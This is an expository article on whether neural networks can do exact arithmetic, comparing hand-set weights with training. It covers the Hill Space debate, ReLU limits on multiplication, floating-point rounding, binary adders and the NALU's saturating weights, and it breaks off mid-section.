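# Exact arithmetic in neural networks: training the weights or setting them by hand

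## What it means for a network to do exact arithmetic

An artificial neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network multiplies its inputs by the weights, adds up the products, usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums, and passes on the result. Programmers usually let a training procedure adjust the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. That makes sense for recognising faces or continuing a sentence, where nobody can write the rule down. But everyone learns the rule for addition at school, and for some networks a person can work out the right weights on paper before any training. So arithmetic is convenient for studying what training contributes, because the correct answer is available for every input.

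In July 2025 the user peili7 posted *Hill Space*, a page on Justin DuJardin's website, to the forum Hacker News under the heading "Neural nets that do perfect arithmetic (to 10⁻¹⁶ precision)". One reader, yorwba, wrote that the author seemed "a bit too excited" that the dot product of [a, b] and [1, 1] is a + b. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the products, which here gives a × 1 + b × 1.) Yorwba added that anyone who knew in advance that they needed a + b could skip the network. Another reader, tatjam, remarked that anyone could choose these weights manually and that the precision was unsurprising, since the processor carries out the same operations as it would for ordinary addition.

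The author had a different complaint. An entry that peili7 posted on a link aggregator as *Transforming Neural Networks for Mathematical Excellence* preserves what look like the page's opening lines. In them, the author says that most neural networks struggle with basic arithmetic: "They approximate, they fail on extrapolation, and they're ..." The author then asks whether there is a way to make them systematic. On this reading, the achievement would be a network whose training dependably ends at the right weights, not the sum itself. To that end, the design passes the weights through functions (tanh and sigmoid) that push them towards −1, 0 and 1. Tatjam similarly suggested that the real lesson might be that training becomes reliable when these functions are "stiff" enough, meaning that they change sharply and then flatten out. A third reader, trueismywork, replied that people who solve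 linear equations numerically have known about stiff functions for decades, and that such functions do not scale in the way training needs.

The critics seem plainly right about the example. It is harder to tell whether they are right about the claim, because most of their objections are about the result, while the author's claim, on this reading, is about how the network reaches it.

### Weights, loss and training

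A single unit of a network computes a weighted sum by multiplying each input by its weight, adding the products, and adding a constant. *A Geometric Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2017) points out that this is also the formula for the distance from a point to a plane, positive on one side and negative on the other. Each weight therefore determines how strongly one input counts, and together the weights determine where the dividing plane lies.

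Most units then apply an activation function, the fixed curve mentioned above. The sigmoid maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and the popular ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without such a curve, extra layers can't compute anything new, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A network can add two plain numbers without a curve, but it needs one to compute whether to carry a 1.

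Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, often the average squared difference. Practitioners rarely try to bring it to zero. *Precision Machine Learning* (2022) says this is usually because the loss only stands in for something else, such as accuracy, and because the data may contain uncertainty that rules out perfect prediction. The second reason doesn't apply to sums, which contain no such uncertainty.

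Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. It calculates how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight increases, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Suppose a network with output w₁a + w₂b starts at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.2 and trains on the single example 1 + 2 = 3. Its output is 0.9, which is 2.1 too low. The slope of the squared error is 2 × (−2.1) × 1 = −4.2 for the first weight and 2 × (−2.1) × 2 = −8.4 for the second. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.92 and 1.04, and the output becomes 0.92 + 2.08 = 3. This is correct for the training example, but the network would need both weights to be 1 to add every pair of numbers correctly.

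The loss on that example is zero, so training on it alone would stop here, with the wrong weights. The same network outputs 2.88 for 2 + 1 and 93.04 for 100 + 1. Adding a second example that is not a multiple of the first fixes this, because only the weights [1, 1] fit both, and enough small steps will converge on them. A larger network with activation functions between its layers has no such guarantee, because many settings of its weights can come close to a + b on the training examples but not elsewhere.

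Training also involves chance. It usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and the seed is the number that fixes those random choices for one run. A run with one seed may reach a perfect solution while a run with another gets stuck, so researchers in this area report how many seeds succeed. For example, *The Domain Mixed Unit* (Curry, 2025) proposes a new arithmetic layer and claims the highest percentage solved over all seeds on multiplication and division. Weights set by hand have no seed and no success rate. Because training can fail on some seeds, training a network reliably could be a real result even where the weights are obvious.

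### One number or a string of digits

The second objection in Yorwba's comment matters more for the rest of the subject. Networks can add two entries of a list, but they struggle with arithmetic because numbers usually reach them in some other form, such as a sequence of digits, and because people want one general design that can also do other work, such as predicting text.

In the simpler form, each operand is one real value on one input. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, by Trask, Hill and colleagues, which *Hill Space* cites, builds its module around this form. The module represents a quantity as the size of a signal, and learned gates select which operation to apply to it. Addition is then the dot product of the operands with [1, 1], for operands of any size the number format can hold.

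With digits, 289 is three separate symbols, and nothing in the symbols themselves gives the 2 a hundred times the value it would have in the last place. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses this form for small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, which predict a sum character by character. Its test sums show how the difficulty grows:

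- 241+320=0561 needs no carry at all, so each column is independent of the others.
- 289+173=0462 carries twice. The units give 12, so the network must write 2 and carry 1; the tens give 8 + 7 + 1 = 16, so it must write 6 and carry 1 into the hundreds.
- 782+289=1071 carries out of the hundreds as well and creates a new thousands digit.

If aᵢ and bᵢ are the digits in column i and cᵢ is the incoming carry, the digit to write is the remainder of aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ after division by 10, and the outgoing carry is 1 if that total is at least 10 and 0 otherwise. Both jump when the total goes from 9 to 10, the digit from 9 to 0 and the carry from 0 to 1. In 999 + 1, a single carry passes through every column, and a network that writes the answer from left to right has to work out the leading digit first, even though it depends on the units.

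A dot product with weights of 100, 10 and 1 turns the digits of 289 into the value 289, and including the second operand's digits with the same weights gives the total, 462, in one step. But the answer has to come out as the symbols 4, 6 and 2, and no weighted sum can split a value into digits, so the jumps only move from the addition to the output.

In the thread *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (ks2048, 2026), a commenter called Lerc wrote that "ten digits is not the same thing as a number". Lerc added that a network may well produce the right digits without forming the number as a single quantity, much as an adder chip handles only a row of on-off signals.

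Far larger systems than these have also had trouble with the digit form. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-rithmetic* that the leading language models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, added whole numbers less accurately as the numbers grew longer. Most of the errors came from lining up the wrong digits or missing a carry. Those models are no longer the newest, but these are the errors one would expect from the column rule. Size may not be the main obstacle. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) report in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* that even simple networks can generalise far beyond their training examples, given a suitable input format and carrying rule.

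### Exactness and rounding

A network is exact, in the sense used from here on, if its output is correct on every input of a stated domain, up to the rounding of the number format. A high score on a test sample is not enough. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, express the difference in two formulas. Write θ for all the weights together and ℓ(x, θ) for the loss on input x. Ordinary training aims at a small average,

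L(θ) = E[ℓ(x, θ)], with x drawn from some distribution of inputs,

whereas exact learning, a notion they take from Angluin's work of 1988, aims at a small worst case,

L*(θ) = sup ℓ(x, θ), taken over every possible x.

This simplified version is for tasks with one right answer per input. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, a single wrong sum anywhere in the domain makes L* equal 1. György and colleagues also note that the worst-case loss equals the average loss under the least favourable distribution of inputs, so an exact network is one that would pass every possible test within the domain.

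The gap between the two measures can be very large. Suppose a network adds numbers of up to ten digits and errs only when a carry starts in the units and runs through all nine remaining columns. For random digits, the units produce a carry with probability 0.45. Each later column passes the carry on without producing one of its own only if its two digits add up to 9, which has probability 0.1. The network therefore fails on about one sum in 2.2 billion. It is not exact, but it would almost certainly get a perfect score on a test of a million random sums.

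A claim that a network does exact arithmetic has to specify the domain of inputs it covers. *Exact Constrained Training* describes a network for adding 8-bit integers that reaches 100% accuracy "across the entire domain". That claim is complete because the domain is known to contain 256 × 256 = 65,536 ordered pairs. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a similar 8-bit network whose programmer checked it on "all 32,385 possible input combinations". That is slightly fewer than the 32,896 possible pairs, even if the order of the operands is ignored. The omission may be harmless, but it shows that a test described as covering all inputs can easily miss a few.

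Computers commonly store real values in double precision, a 64-bit format with 53 significant binary digits. Storing a number in this format, or adding two numbers, can introduce a relative rounding error of up to 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because of this rounding, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004 on most machines. Double precision can store every whole number exactly up to 2⁵³, which is 9,007,199,254,740,992, but the next whole number is rounded to a neighbour. *Stress Testing Machine Learning at 10^10 Scale* (2026) calls this limit the "Float Wall" and gets past it by treating numbers as exact sequences of digits. Neural networks often run in smaller formats with much lower limits, such as 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, in single precision and 256 in the 16-bit format bfloat16. Using digits removes the limit, but adding them requires carrying, whereas adding two real values is trivial.

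Tatjam's remark about precision follows directly. If both weights are exactly 1, multiplying by them changes nothing, the processor rounds once when it adds, and the network's error is the error of ordinary addition. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ is then a property of the number format. It also gives some information about the weights, because a weight that training left at 0.999999 would pass most tests on small numbers but be off by 1 on an operand of a million. Training does not normally reach the limit of the format. Deng, Hu and colleagues observe in *Constructing Machine-Precision Neural Networks with Quasi-Interpolants* that networks struggle to train to machine precision even on simple interpolation tasks, and they give an explicit construction that provably reaches it.

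### Representing, finding and keeping an algorithm

Much of the disagreement over *Hill Space* comes from treating three questions as one: whether a network can represent the algorithm, whether training finds it, and whether training keeps it.

Representation concerns only whether suitable weights exist. The weights [1, 1] add two real values exactly. For decimal digits, a unit can compute the carry by giving both digits and the incoming carry a weight of 1 and outputting 1 when their sum reaches 10. In ks2048's thread, the user blackbear_ noted that a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at each successive digit, could add binary numbers of unseen lengths, and that a person could easily work out its weights by hand.

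blackbear_ added that whether training would arrive at the same weights was "another matter entirely", and there is good evidence for that. Trask and colleagues showed that networks able to represent the identity function, whose output equals its input, typically fail to learn it in a form that holds outside the training range. György and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhang and others on transformers that had the capacity to solve simple reasoning problems. After training, these networks were perfect on new examples from the training distribution but performed at chance level on a different one. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) also starts from the observation that trained networks do not generalise perfectly on discrete operations, but then works out conditions under which they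 can.

Further training can change weights that already add correctly. If the only task is noise-free addition, the loss and its slope are both zero at [1, 1], so gradient descent leaves the weights where they are. Any other term in the loss can move them. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pulls both slightly below 1, and training a language model on text creates many such pulls at once. When someone in ks2048's thread proposed building a ready-made adder into a language model before its main training, the user ACCount37 thought it might work but warned that not every handcrafted circuit "would survive gradient pressure as is". The adder would have to be designed to resist the pressure, or the programmer would have to freeze its weights. Even then, ACCount37 added, the rest of the model would still have to discover the adder and learn to use it for addition.

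## Setting the weights by hand

Setting weights by hand requires rewriting the arithmetic as weighted sums and activation functions. Sometimes this takes one line of algebra, but the choice of activation function can make multiplication easy or impossible.

### Sums and products of real numbers

A single linear unit, which has no activation function, adds two real numbers when its weights are [1, 1]. With weights [1, −1] it subtracts, and with n weights of 1 it adds n numbers. Some architectures put a ReLU on every unit, which would turn negative sums into 0. Two units can then replace the linear unit, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every z. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, likewise give a width of two and a depth of one for ordinary addition.

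A weighted sum of two numbers plus a constant cannot compute their product. The constant would have to be 0 because 0 × 0 = 0, and doubling both inputs would then double the output when it should quadruple it. The multiplication therefore has to come from the activation function.

With logarithms this is simple. For positive inputs, log(xy) = log x + log y, so

xy = exp(log x + log y).

To multiply two positive numbers, two units take their logarithms, a linear unit with weights [1, 1] adds them, and a last unit applies the exponential. Changing the linear unit's weights to [1, −1] gives division. Zero and negative numbers have no real logarithm, so the designer must handle zeros and signs separately. This method also loses precision, because a small absolute error in the exponent becomes a relative error of the same size in the product. If the product is about 10¹⁵, the logarithms add up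 to about 34.5, and double precision rounds a number of that size by up to 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵. This rounding alone can move the answer by 3 or 4, although double precision can store every whole number in that range.

A squaring activation avoids the trouble with signs, because

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4.

A network can multiply two numbers exactly with two hidden units that square their inputs. One unit has weights [1, 1], the other has [1, −1], and the output weights are ¼ and −¼. For 7 × 5, the squares are 12² = 144 and 2² = 4, and a quarter of their difference is 35. Students can rediscover this network in Bowdoin College's exercise *Can neural networks multiply?* If the activation is instead a squared ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs, each square takes two units, since z² = ReLU(z)² + ReLU(−z)². The network then has four hidden units, the number that *Simultaneous Neural Network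 Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2021) gives for exact multiplication.

Rounding can cause errors in this construction too, because the squares may be far larger than the product. For 1,000,000,001 × 1, the square of the sum is 1,000,000,004,000,000,004, but double precision stores only multiples of 128 at that size, so the final 4 is rounded off. The square of the difference is exactly 10¹⁸. Subtracting it and dividing by 4 gives 1,000,000,000, which is off by 1. For whole numbers, the network is exact in double precision as long as |x| + |y| is at most 94,906,265, since neither square can then exceed 2⁵³.

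Most networks offer neither logarithms nor squares. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, showed that any smooth activation σ that is not a straight line can stand in for the square. Around a point where σ curves, σ(z) + σ(−z) is nearly a constant plus σ₂z², where σ₂ is the second derivative there. (The units' constants shift that point to zero.) Putting this into the identity for the squares gives a network with four hidden units:

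xy ≈ [σ(x + y) + σ(−x − y) − σ(x − y) − σ(−x + y)] / 4σ₂.

The approximation improves as the inputs shrink, so the designer multiplies them by a small factor s and the output by 1/s². Lin and colleagues point out that the approximation becomes exact only in the limit, with infinitely large output weights. On a real machine, rounding prevents the error from shrinking to zero. The relative error of the formula shrinks like s², but the four terms become nearly equal, and in double precision their rounding errors contribute about 10⁻¹⁶/s². The total error is smallest near s = 10⁻⁴, where about eight digits are correct.

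### Why a ReLU network cannot equal xy

The theorem of Lin and colleagues does not cover ReLU, which is straight except at one corner. No finite ReLU network computes xy exactly for all x and y in an interval.

To see why, feed the same number x to both inputs, so that the network has to return x². Each unit in the first layer computes a straight-line function of x and replaces its negative part with 0, which creates at most one corner. Later layers add up such functions and clip the results again, which can create more corners, but only finitely many because the network has finitely many units. The output is a straight line between neighbouring corners. A straight line meets the parabola x² in at most two points, so the network is wrong everywhere else on that piece.

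The argument also gives a minimum for the network's error. Over a piece of width h, the best straight line differs from x² by h²/8 at some point. A network with N linear pieces between 0 and 1 must have at least one piece of width 1/N or more, so its largest error is at least 1/(8N²). Training can reduce this error but not to zero.

Depth makes pieces cheap. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, starts with a "tooth" function g that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. A few ReLU units compute it. Applying g to its own output doubles the number of teeth each time, so s applications give a sawtooth gₛ with 2ˢ⁻¹ teeth. Subtracting scaled sawtooths from x gives

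f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − g_m(x)/4ᵐ,

which agrees with x² at 2ᵐ + 1 evenly spaced points and joins them with straight lines. At x = ½, for example, f₁ gives ½ − ¼ = ¼. The largest error is 2^(−2m−2), so each additional tooth layer divides it by four. Three copies of the squaring network then give an approximate product through xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the squaring network a width of at most 5 and a depth of at most ⌈½ log₂(1/ε)⌉ + 1 for an error of ε. 28 layers are therefore enough to bring the error down to 2⁻⁵³, the rounding unit of double precision. This bound is on the absolute error, so the relative error can still be large for small inputs. With 27 sawtooths, the first piece of the construction is the line 2⁻²⁷x, which at x = 10⁻¹⁰ is about 75 times the true square.

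Choosing a different tooth function would not help much. In *Neural Approximation by Function Composition*, Huang and Zhang (2026) kept the scheme of repeating one function and shrinking each repetition by a fixed factor, but allowed any continuous function made of finitely many straight pieces. The error in approximating a square still can't fall faster than in proportion to 4⁻ᴸ after L repetitions. They then built a smooth activation, √(1 + ReLU(t)²) − 1, with which the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each repetition while the weights stay bounded, though the error is still not zero.

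The impossibility does depend on the inputs filling an interval. The exercise from Bowdoin College also asks for a ReLU network that multiplies when both inputs come from the set −1, 0 and 1. One solution puts absolute values where the squares were:

xy = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / 2, with |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

This is correct for all nine pairs. For ½ × ½ the same network returns ½.

### When there are only finitely many numbers

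Every computer number format has finitely many values, so the rounded products of all pairs of numbers form a very large but finite table. The proof about parabolas does not apply to such tables. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that floating-point networks with suitable activations can represent the rounded version of any real function whose inputs lie between −1 and 1.

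Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that four layers are enough to represent every function between floating-point numbers over almost the whole range of the format. This holds for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other common activations, and for any order in which the hardware adds the terms of a weighted sum. It also holds for the identity function, which is the same as having no activation, because rounding makes the layers slightly nonlinear.

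The proof fails for the cosine and for 1 + x². Both are so flat near 0 that no first-layer weights give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive number, and later layers can't recover the difference. The results are nearly the opposite in real arithmetic, where a ReLU network can't multiply and 1 + x² works as well as x², because the two 1s cancel in the identity.

These theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that the resulting multiplier is usable. Kratsios and colleagues give a general recipe for fixed-precision numbers, which places a narrow spike at every possible input, with a height equal to the required output. Two 64-bit operands would need about 3.4 × 10³⁸ spikes, and they call the size in the worst case "wildly infeasible". A counting argument from Lin and colleagues shows why no general recipe can do much better. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of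 n bits, so specifying a network for an arbitrary one of them takes at least 2ⁿ bits.

Kratsios and colleagues also convert algorithms directly, by replacing each elementary operation with a small ReLU network that performs it exactly. For a format with precision q, the depth and width grow in proportion to q for addition and to q² for multiplication. Results wrap around when they overflow. These networks are small enough to build because they follow an algorithm, which operates on bits.

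### Binary addition in two layers

Write the operands as bits a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, starting from the lowest, and do the same with b. Let c_k be the carry into position k, with c₀ = 0. At school one finds each carry from the one before it, but there is a way to get them all at once. The columns below position k send a carry into it exactly when their combined value is too large for k bits, so

c_k = 1 if Σ_{j<k} 2ʲ(a_j + b_j) ≥ 2ᵏ, and 0 otherwise.

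The condition compares a weighted sum with a fixed number, which is what a threshold unit does. One layer of threshold units therefore computes every carry in parallel. The next layer computes the sum bits:

s_k = a_k + b_k + c_k − 2c_{k+1}.

The column total a_k + b_k + c_k lies between 0 and 3. If it is 2 or 3, there is a carry into the next column, and subtracting 2 from the total gives the output bit. The second layer needs the original bits as well as the carries. The original bits can either bypass the first layer or pass through it in threshold units with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 1.

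For 1011 + 0110, which is 11 + 6, the calculation runs as follows:

| Position k | a_k | b_k | Value of the lower columns | 2ᵏ | c_k | s_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |

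Reading the last column from the bottom gives 10001, or 17.

Networks of this kind date back to at least 1995, when Cannas, in *Arithmetic Perceptrons*, constructed a network with one hidden layer that adds two N-bit numbers. Cannas derived the weights and thresholds exactly for arbitrary N and for several architectures, and noted that the designs extend easily to operations such as subtraction.

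ReLU units can do the same job, even though they have no jump. If T is a whole number, ReLU(T − m + 1) − ReLU(T − m) is 1 when T is at least m and 0 when it is smaller. The expression slopes from 0 to 1 only between m − 1 and m, where there are no whole numbers. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) proves that one hidden layer of 8d ReLU units is enough to add two d-bit numbers. Bit k of the sum depends only on T, the combined value of columns 0 to k. The bit is 1 if T is at least 2ᵏ but below 2ᵏ⁺¹, or if T is at least 3 × 2ᵏ, so each bit needs three comparisons, or six ReLU units.

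All these weights double from one position to the next, so eventually the number format can't represent their sums exactly. In single precision, a threshold unit that follows the carry formula works up to position 24 but fails at position 25 on 33,554,431 + 0. The first operand is one less than 2²⁵ and should produce no carry, but single precision rounds it up to 2²⁵, so the unit outputs a carry. In double precision, the same failure first occurs at position 54.

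### One column per step

A recurrent network reuses one small set of weights for every column and needs to keep only the carry from one step to the next.

In *Exercises*, written for a university course on neural networks, Shkurti and Gilitschenski give every weight of a network with three hidden threshold units. Each hidden unit adds the two input bits and the previous carry, all with weight 1, to get the column total. Constants of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5 make the units switch on when the total reaches 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The second unit's output is the carry, so only that output feeds back into the next step. The output unit weights the three hidden units by [1, −1, 1] and has a constant of −0.5, so it outputs 1 when the total is 1 or 3.

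For 1011 + 0110 with an extra column of zeros at the top, the totals from the lowest column upwards are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The network writes 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, and its carry is 1 after each of the three middle steps.

For 64-bit operands, the two-layer adder needs 64 carry units with 4,160 incoming weights, the largest of them 2⁶³, but it always finishes after two layers. The serial adder consists of 22 numbers, including zeros, none larger than 2.5 in magnitude, but it takes 65 steps.

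The serial adder and the two-layer network also differ in how much error they tolerate in their weights. In the serial adder, every total has at most three terms and is at least 0.5 away from a threshold, so each weight that forms the total could be off by almost 1/6 without changing any answer. In the two-layer network, even if the designer puts each threshold halfway between two whole numbers, the weights of the last carry unit must be right to about one part in 2⁶⁵. That precision would be hard to reach for any procedure that adjusts weights in small steps.

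Notes on a neural-networks lecture by Bochman (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the designer of a feedforward adder has to fix the maximum number of digits in advance, and that what the network does at one end of a long number doesn't apply at the other, because the weights there are different. The serial adder's totals never exceed 3, so it adds numbers of any length exactly, given enough steps. This depends on the hard threshold, because a sigmoid would make each carry slightly wrong and pass the error on to the next column.

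Some designs fall in between. In the one by Back de Luca and colleagues, all columns add their bits at once, then all pass their carries up one place, and this repeats until nothing changes. It takes at most 2ℓ steps for ℓ-bit numbers. Extra layers can also replace the enormous weights. Siu and Bruck showed in *Neural computation of arithmetic functions* that a threshold network of polynomial size can multiply two n-bit numbers in only four layers, with weights that need about log n bits of accuracy instead of n. People have since set transformer weights by hand for ten-digit decimal addition.

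### What a construction leaves open

Setting the weights by hand proves that the architecture can represent the algorithm and puts an upper limit on the number of units needed. It doesn't show whether training would find those weights. Gradient descent can't train the threshold adders as they stand, because the slope of a hard threshold is zero everywhere except at the jump. A small change in a weight therefore almost never changes the loss, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to adjust the weights.

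Softer activations remove that obstacle, but Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that it was not the only one. They trained 84 standard recurrent network configurations on the column-by-column task, each with three seeds, using all 400 pairs from a range of 20 integers. They then tested the networks on 62,500 pairs of larger numbers. The best reached 79.4% accuracy. It had four hidden units, one more than the hand-set adder, so a shortage of units does not explain the failure. The training sets were small and the training recipe was the same throughout, so the result is evidence about that recipe and not about training in general.

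Lan and colleagues' own method was a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps those that are small and fit the data well. From the same 400 pairs, it found a network that adds the two bits and the carry, halves the total and rounds down to get the new carry, and outputs the total minus twice the new carry. This is the formula for s_k again, and a short proof by induction shows that the network is correct for integers of any length.

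The same search failed on a harder task, predicting sequences with two kinds of nested brackets. The task requires a memory for which bracket was opened last, and Lan and colleagues had built a network with such a memory by hand to make sure a solution existed. On their measure of size and fit, where lower is better, the handmade network scored 147,804. The best network the search found scored 148,497 and still got some sequences wrong.

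## Arithmetic units whose weights are pushed towards -1, 0 and 1

The exact constructions for sums and products of real numbers use only three weight values: 1 to add or multiply, −1 to subtract or divide, and 0 to leave an input out. An arithmetic unit is a layer that computes with weights like these, so gradient descent only has to select them. If the layer pushes its weights towards these values from the start, training might end on them, and the layer would then compute correctly for numbers of any size. Trask and colleagues tried this in 2018 with the weight functions that *Hill Space* later adopted.

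### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit, or NALU, calculates each weight W from two trainable numbers, Ŵ and M̂:

W = tanh(Ŵ) × σ(M̂),

where σ is the sigmoid. The tanh supplies the sign, and the sigmoid switches the input on or off. With Ŵ = 8 and M̂ = 12 the weight is 0.999994, and with M̂ = −12 it is 0.000006. Trask and colleagues did not force the weights to be exactly −1, 0 or 1, because they expected a hard constraint to make learning difficult. Their formula is smooth, so gradient descent can train it, and the three wanted values lie where the two functions flatten out. Nothing rules out the values in between, however. Ŵ = 0.5 and M̂ = 5 give a weight of 0.46.

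Two paths share these weights. One is an ordinary weighted sum, a = ΣWx. The other works with logarithms:

m = exp(ΣW log(|x| + ε)),

where the small constant ε keeps the logarithm away from zero. This is the same as raising each |x| + ε to the power W and multiplying the results, so a weight of 1 multiplies, −1 divides and ½ takes a square root. A gate g = σ(Gx), with trainable weights G, mixes the two paths into the output g·a + (1 − g)·m. For the inputs 6 and 3 with weights [1, −1], the first path gives 3 and the second gives 2, and the gate determines which of them comes out.

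The design has two faults even before training. The second path drops the signs, so it returns 18 for −6 × 3. The gate also depends on the inputs, which Mistry, Farrahi and Hare (2021), in *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules*, show to be a problem with the inputs [2, 2] and [−2, −2]. The gate must be open to add either pair, but negating the inputs changes σ(z) to σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so a gate that is 99% open for the first pair is 1% open for the second.

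Trask and colleagues tested NALU on vectors of random numbers, where the network had to add up two parts of the vector and then combine the two sums with one operation. They scored each network by its error as a percentage of an untrained network's error. On numbers outside the training range, NALU scored 0.0 on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and 0.7 on division. The best ordinary network scored 42.6 on addition, but plain linear layers matched NALU's 0.0 on addition and subtraction.

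The division score outside the training range is suspicious, because NALU scored 5.3 on division inside that range, and a network that had learned to divide should do well on both. Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, attribute this to the scoring. An untrained network's error on the larger numbers is so large that almost any other error looks small in comparison.

### A pass mark for arithmetic

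Madsen and Johansen (2019), in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, had already replaced the score with a pass-or-fail test. They shift the weights of the perfect solution by 10⁻⁵ and measure the resulting network's mean squared error on numbers outside the training range. A trained network passes if its error on those numbers is lower.

Their later example is the function (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄). A network for it has ten weights, eight to form the two sums and two to multiply them. For the inputs 3, 4, 5 and 6, the right answer is 7 × 18 = 126. If the first-layer weights that should be 1 are 0.99999 and those that should be 0 are 0.00001, the output is 125.99946. The boundary between passing and failing is an error of about that size.

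This test is much stricter than earlier ones, but passing it does not prove that a unit is exact, since weights of 0.99999 still give wrong whole numbers once the total exceeds 50,000. A pass mark does let researchers count how often training works. In 4,800 training runs, Madsen and Johansen found that NALU passed on 14% of seeds for addition, 14% for subtraction, and none for multiplication or division.

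### What a saturating weight costs

Some of the trouble comes from the weight formula, because neither tanh nor the sigmoid ever reaches 1. The tanh comes within 10⁻⁵ of 1 at Ŵ ≈ 6.1, and the sigmoid does at M̂ ≈ 11.5. W is their product, so the two gaps add up, and bringing W that close to 1 takes slightly larger values, for example Ŵ = 6.45 and M̂ = 12.2. Both functions are almost flat there, so their gradients are tiny and gradient descent changes Ŵ and M̂ very slowly.

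In the simplest case, a single weight W should be 1, the input is 1 and the loss is the squared error. An unconstrained linear weight moves in proportion to the gap δ = 1 − W, so every step removes the same fraction k of the gap. With k = 0.1, the gap falls from 1 to 10⁻⁵ in 110 steps.

Now let W = tanh(Ŵ). The slope of tanh is 1 − W², which is about 2δ near the limit, and it enters twice: first when the loss determines how far Ŵ moves, and again when the move in Ŵ becomes a move in W. The weight therefore moves in proportion to δ × (2δ)², and with t counting the steps,

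dδ/dt ≈ −4kδ³, which gives δ ≈ 1/√(8kt).

Each additional correct digit multiplies the number of steps by 100. With the same k = 0.1, a gap of 0.01 takes about 13,000 steps and a gap of 10⁻⁵ about 12.5 billion. The full product of tanh and sigmoid scales the same way but needs five times as many steps, mostly because the sigmoid approaches its limit more slowly. A weight of 0 is easier to reach because the tanh is steepest where it passes through 0, so Ŵ can shrink to 0 exponentially without saturating either function.

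Making the functions steeper, as tatjam suggested about *Hill Space*, would not change the square-root law under plain gradient descent. Replacing tanh(Ŵ) with tanh(sŴ) has exactly the same effect as multiplying the step size by s² and the starting value by s, and a larger step size risks overshooting early in training. A later design, the Golden Ratio NALU, makes the two functions about half as steep by replacing the number e with 1.618. When Mistry and colleagues trained it to add on nine ranges of numbers, it had some success on only four, while the original NALU had some success on eight.

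Most people train these units with an optimiser that normalises its steps, usually Adam, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Ideally, the step then no longer depends on the size of the gradient, and Ŵ grows at a constant rate. Since the gap is about 2e^(−2Ŵ), it shrinks exponentially again. At Adam's default step size of 0.001, Ŵ could get from 0 to 6.1 in 6,100 steps. Overshooting does no harm here because a larger Ŵ is always better.

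Adam is somewhat slower than this ideal. Its average of squared gradients covers about the last 1,000 steps, and the gradient for Ŵ falls as δ², so the average still contains much larger gradients from earlier, which makes the steps too small. In the one-weight example, Ŵ settles to a speed of about 0.00012 per step and the gap reaches 10⁻⁵ after roughly 40,000 steps, compared with 12.5 billion. However, Adam adds 10⁻⁸ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and by the time the gap is down to 10⁻⁵, the gradient is smaller than that constant. Normalisation then stops working and the square-root law returns, so a gap of 10⁻⁶ takes more than 600,000 steps and 10⁻⁷ more than 60 million.

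Rounding eventually makes the weight exactly 1. In single precision, tanh(Ŵ) becomes exactly 1 at about Ŵ = 9 and the sigmoid at about M̂ = 17; in double precision the values are about 19 and 37. The calculated slope is then zero as well, so training can no longer change the weight, even if it saturated at the wrong value. A later version of the unit, iNALU, adds a penalty that pushes the trainable numbers out to 20 or −20. At 20, the sigmoid is 2 × 10⁻⁹ short of 1.

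### Clamped weights and a separate multiplication unit

Madsen and Johansen found another problem at the very beginning of training. A designer wants a new unit to be neutral between adding and subtracting, so Ŵ starts at random values that are positive as often as negative. The gradient for M̂ contains the factor tanh(Ŵ), whose average is then zero:

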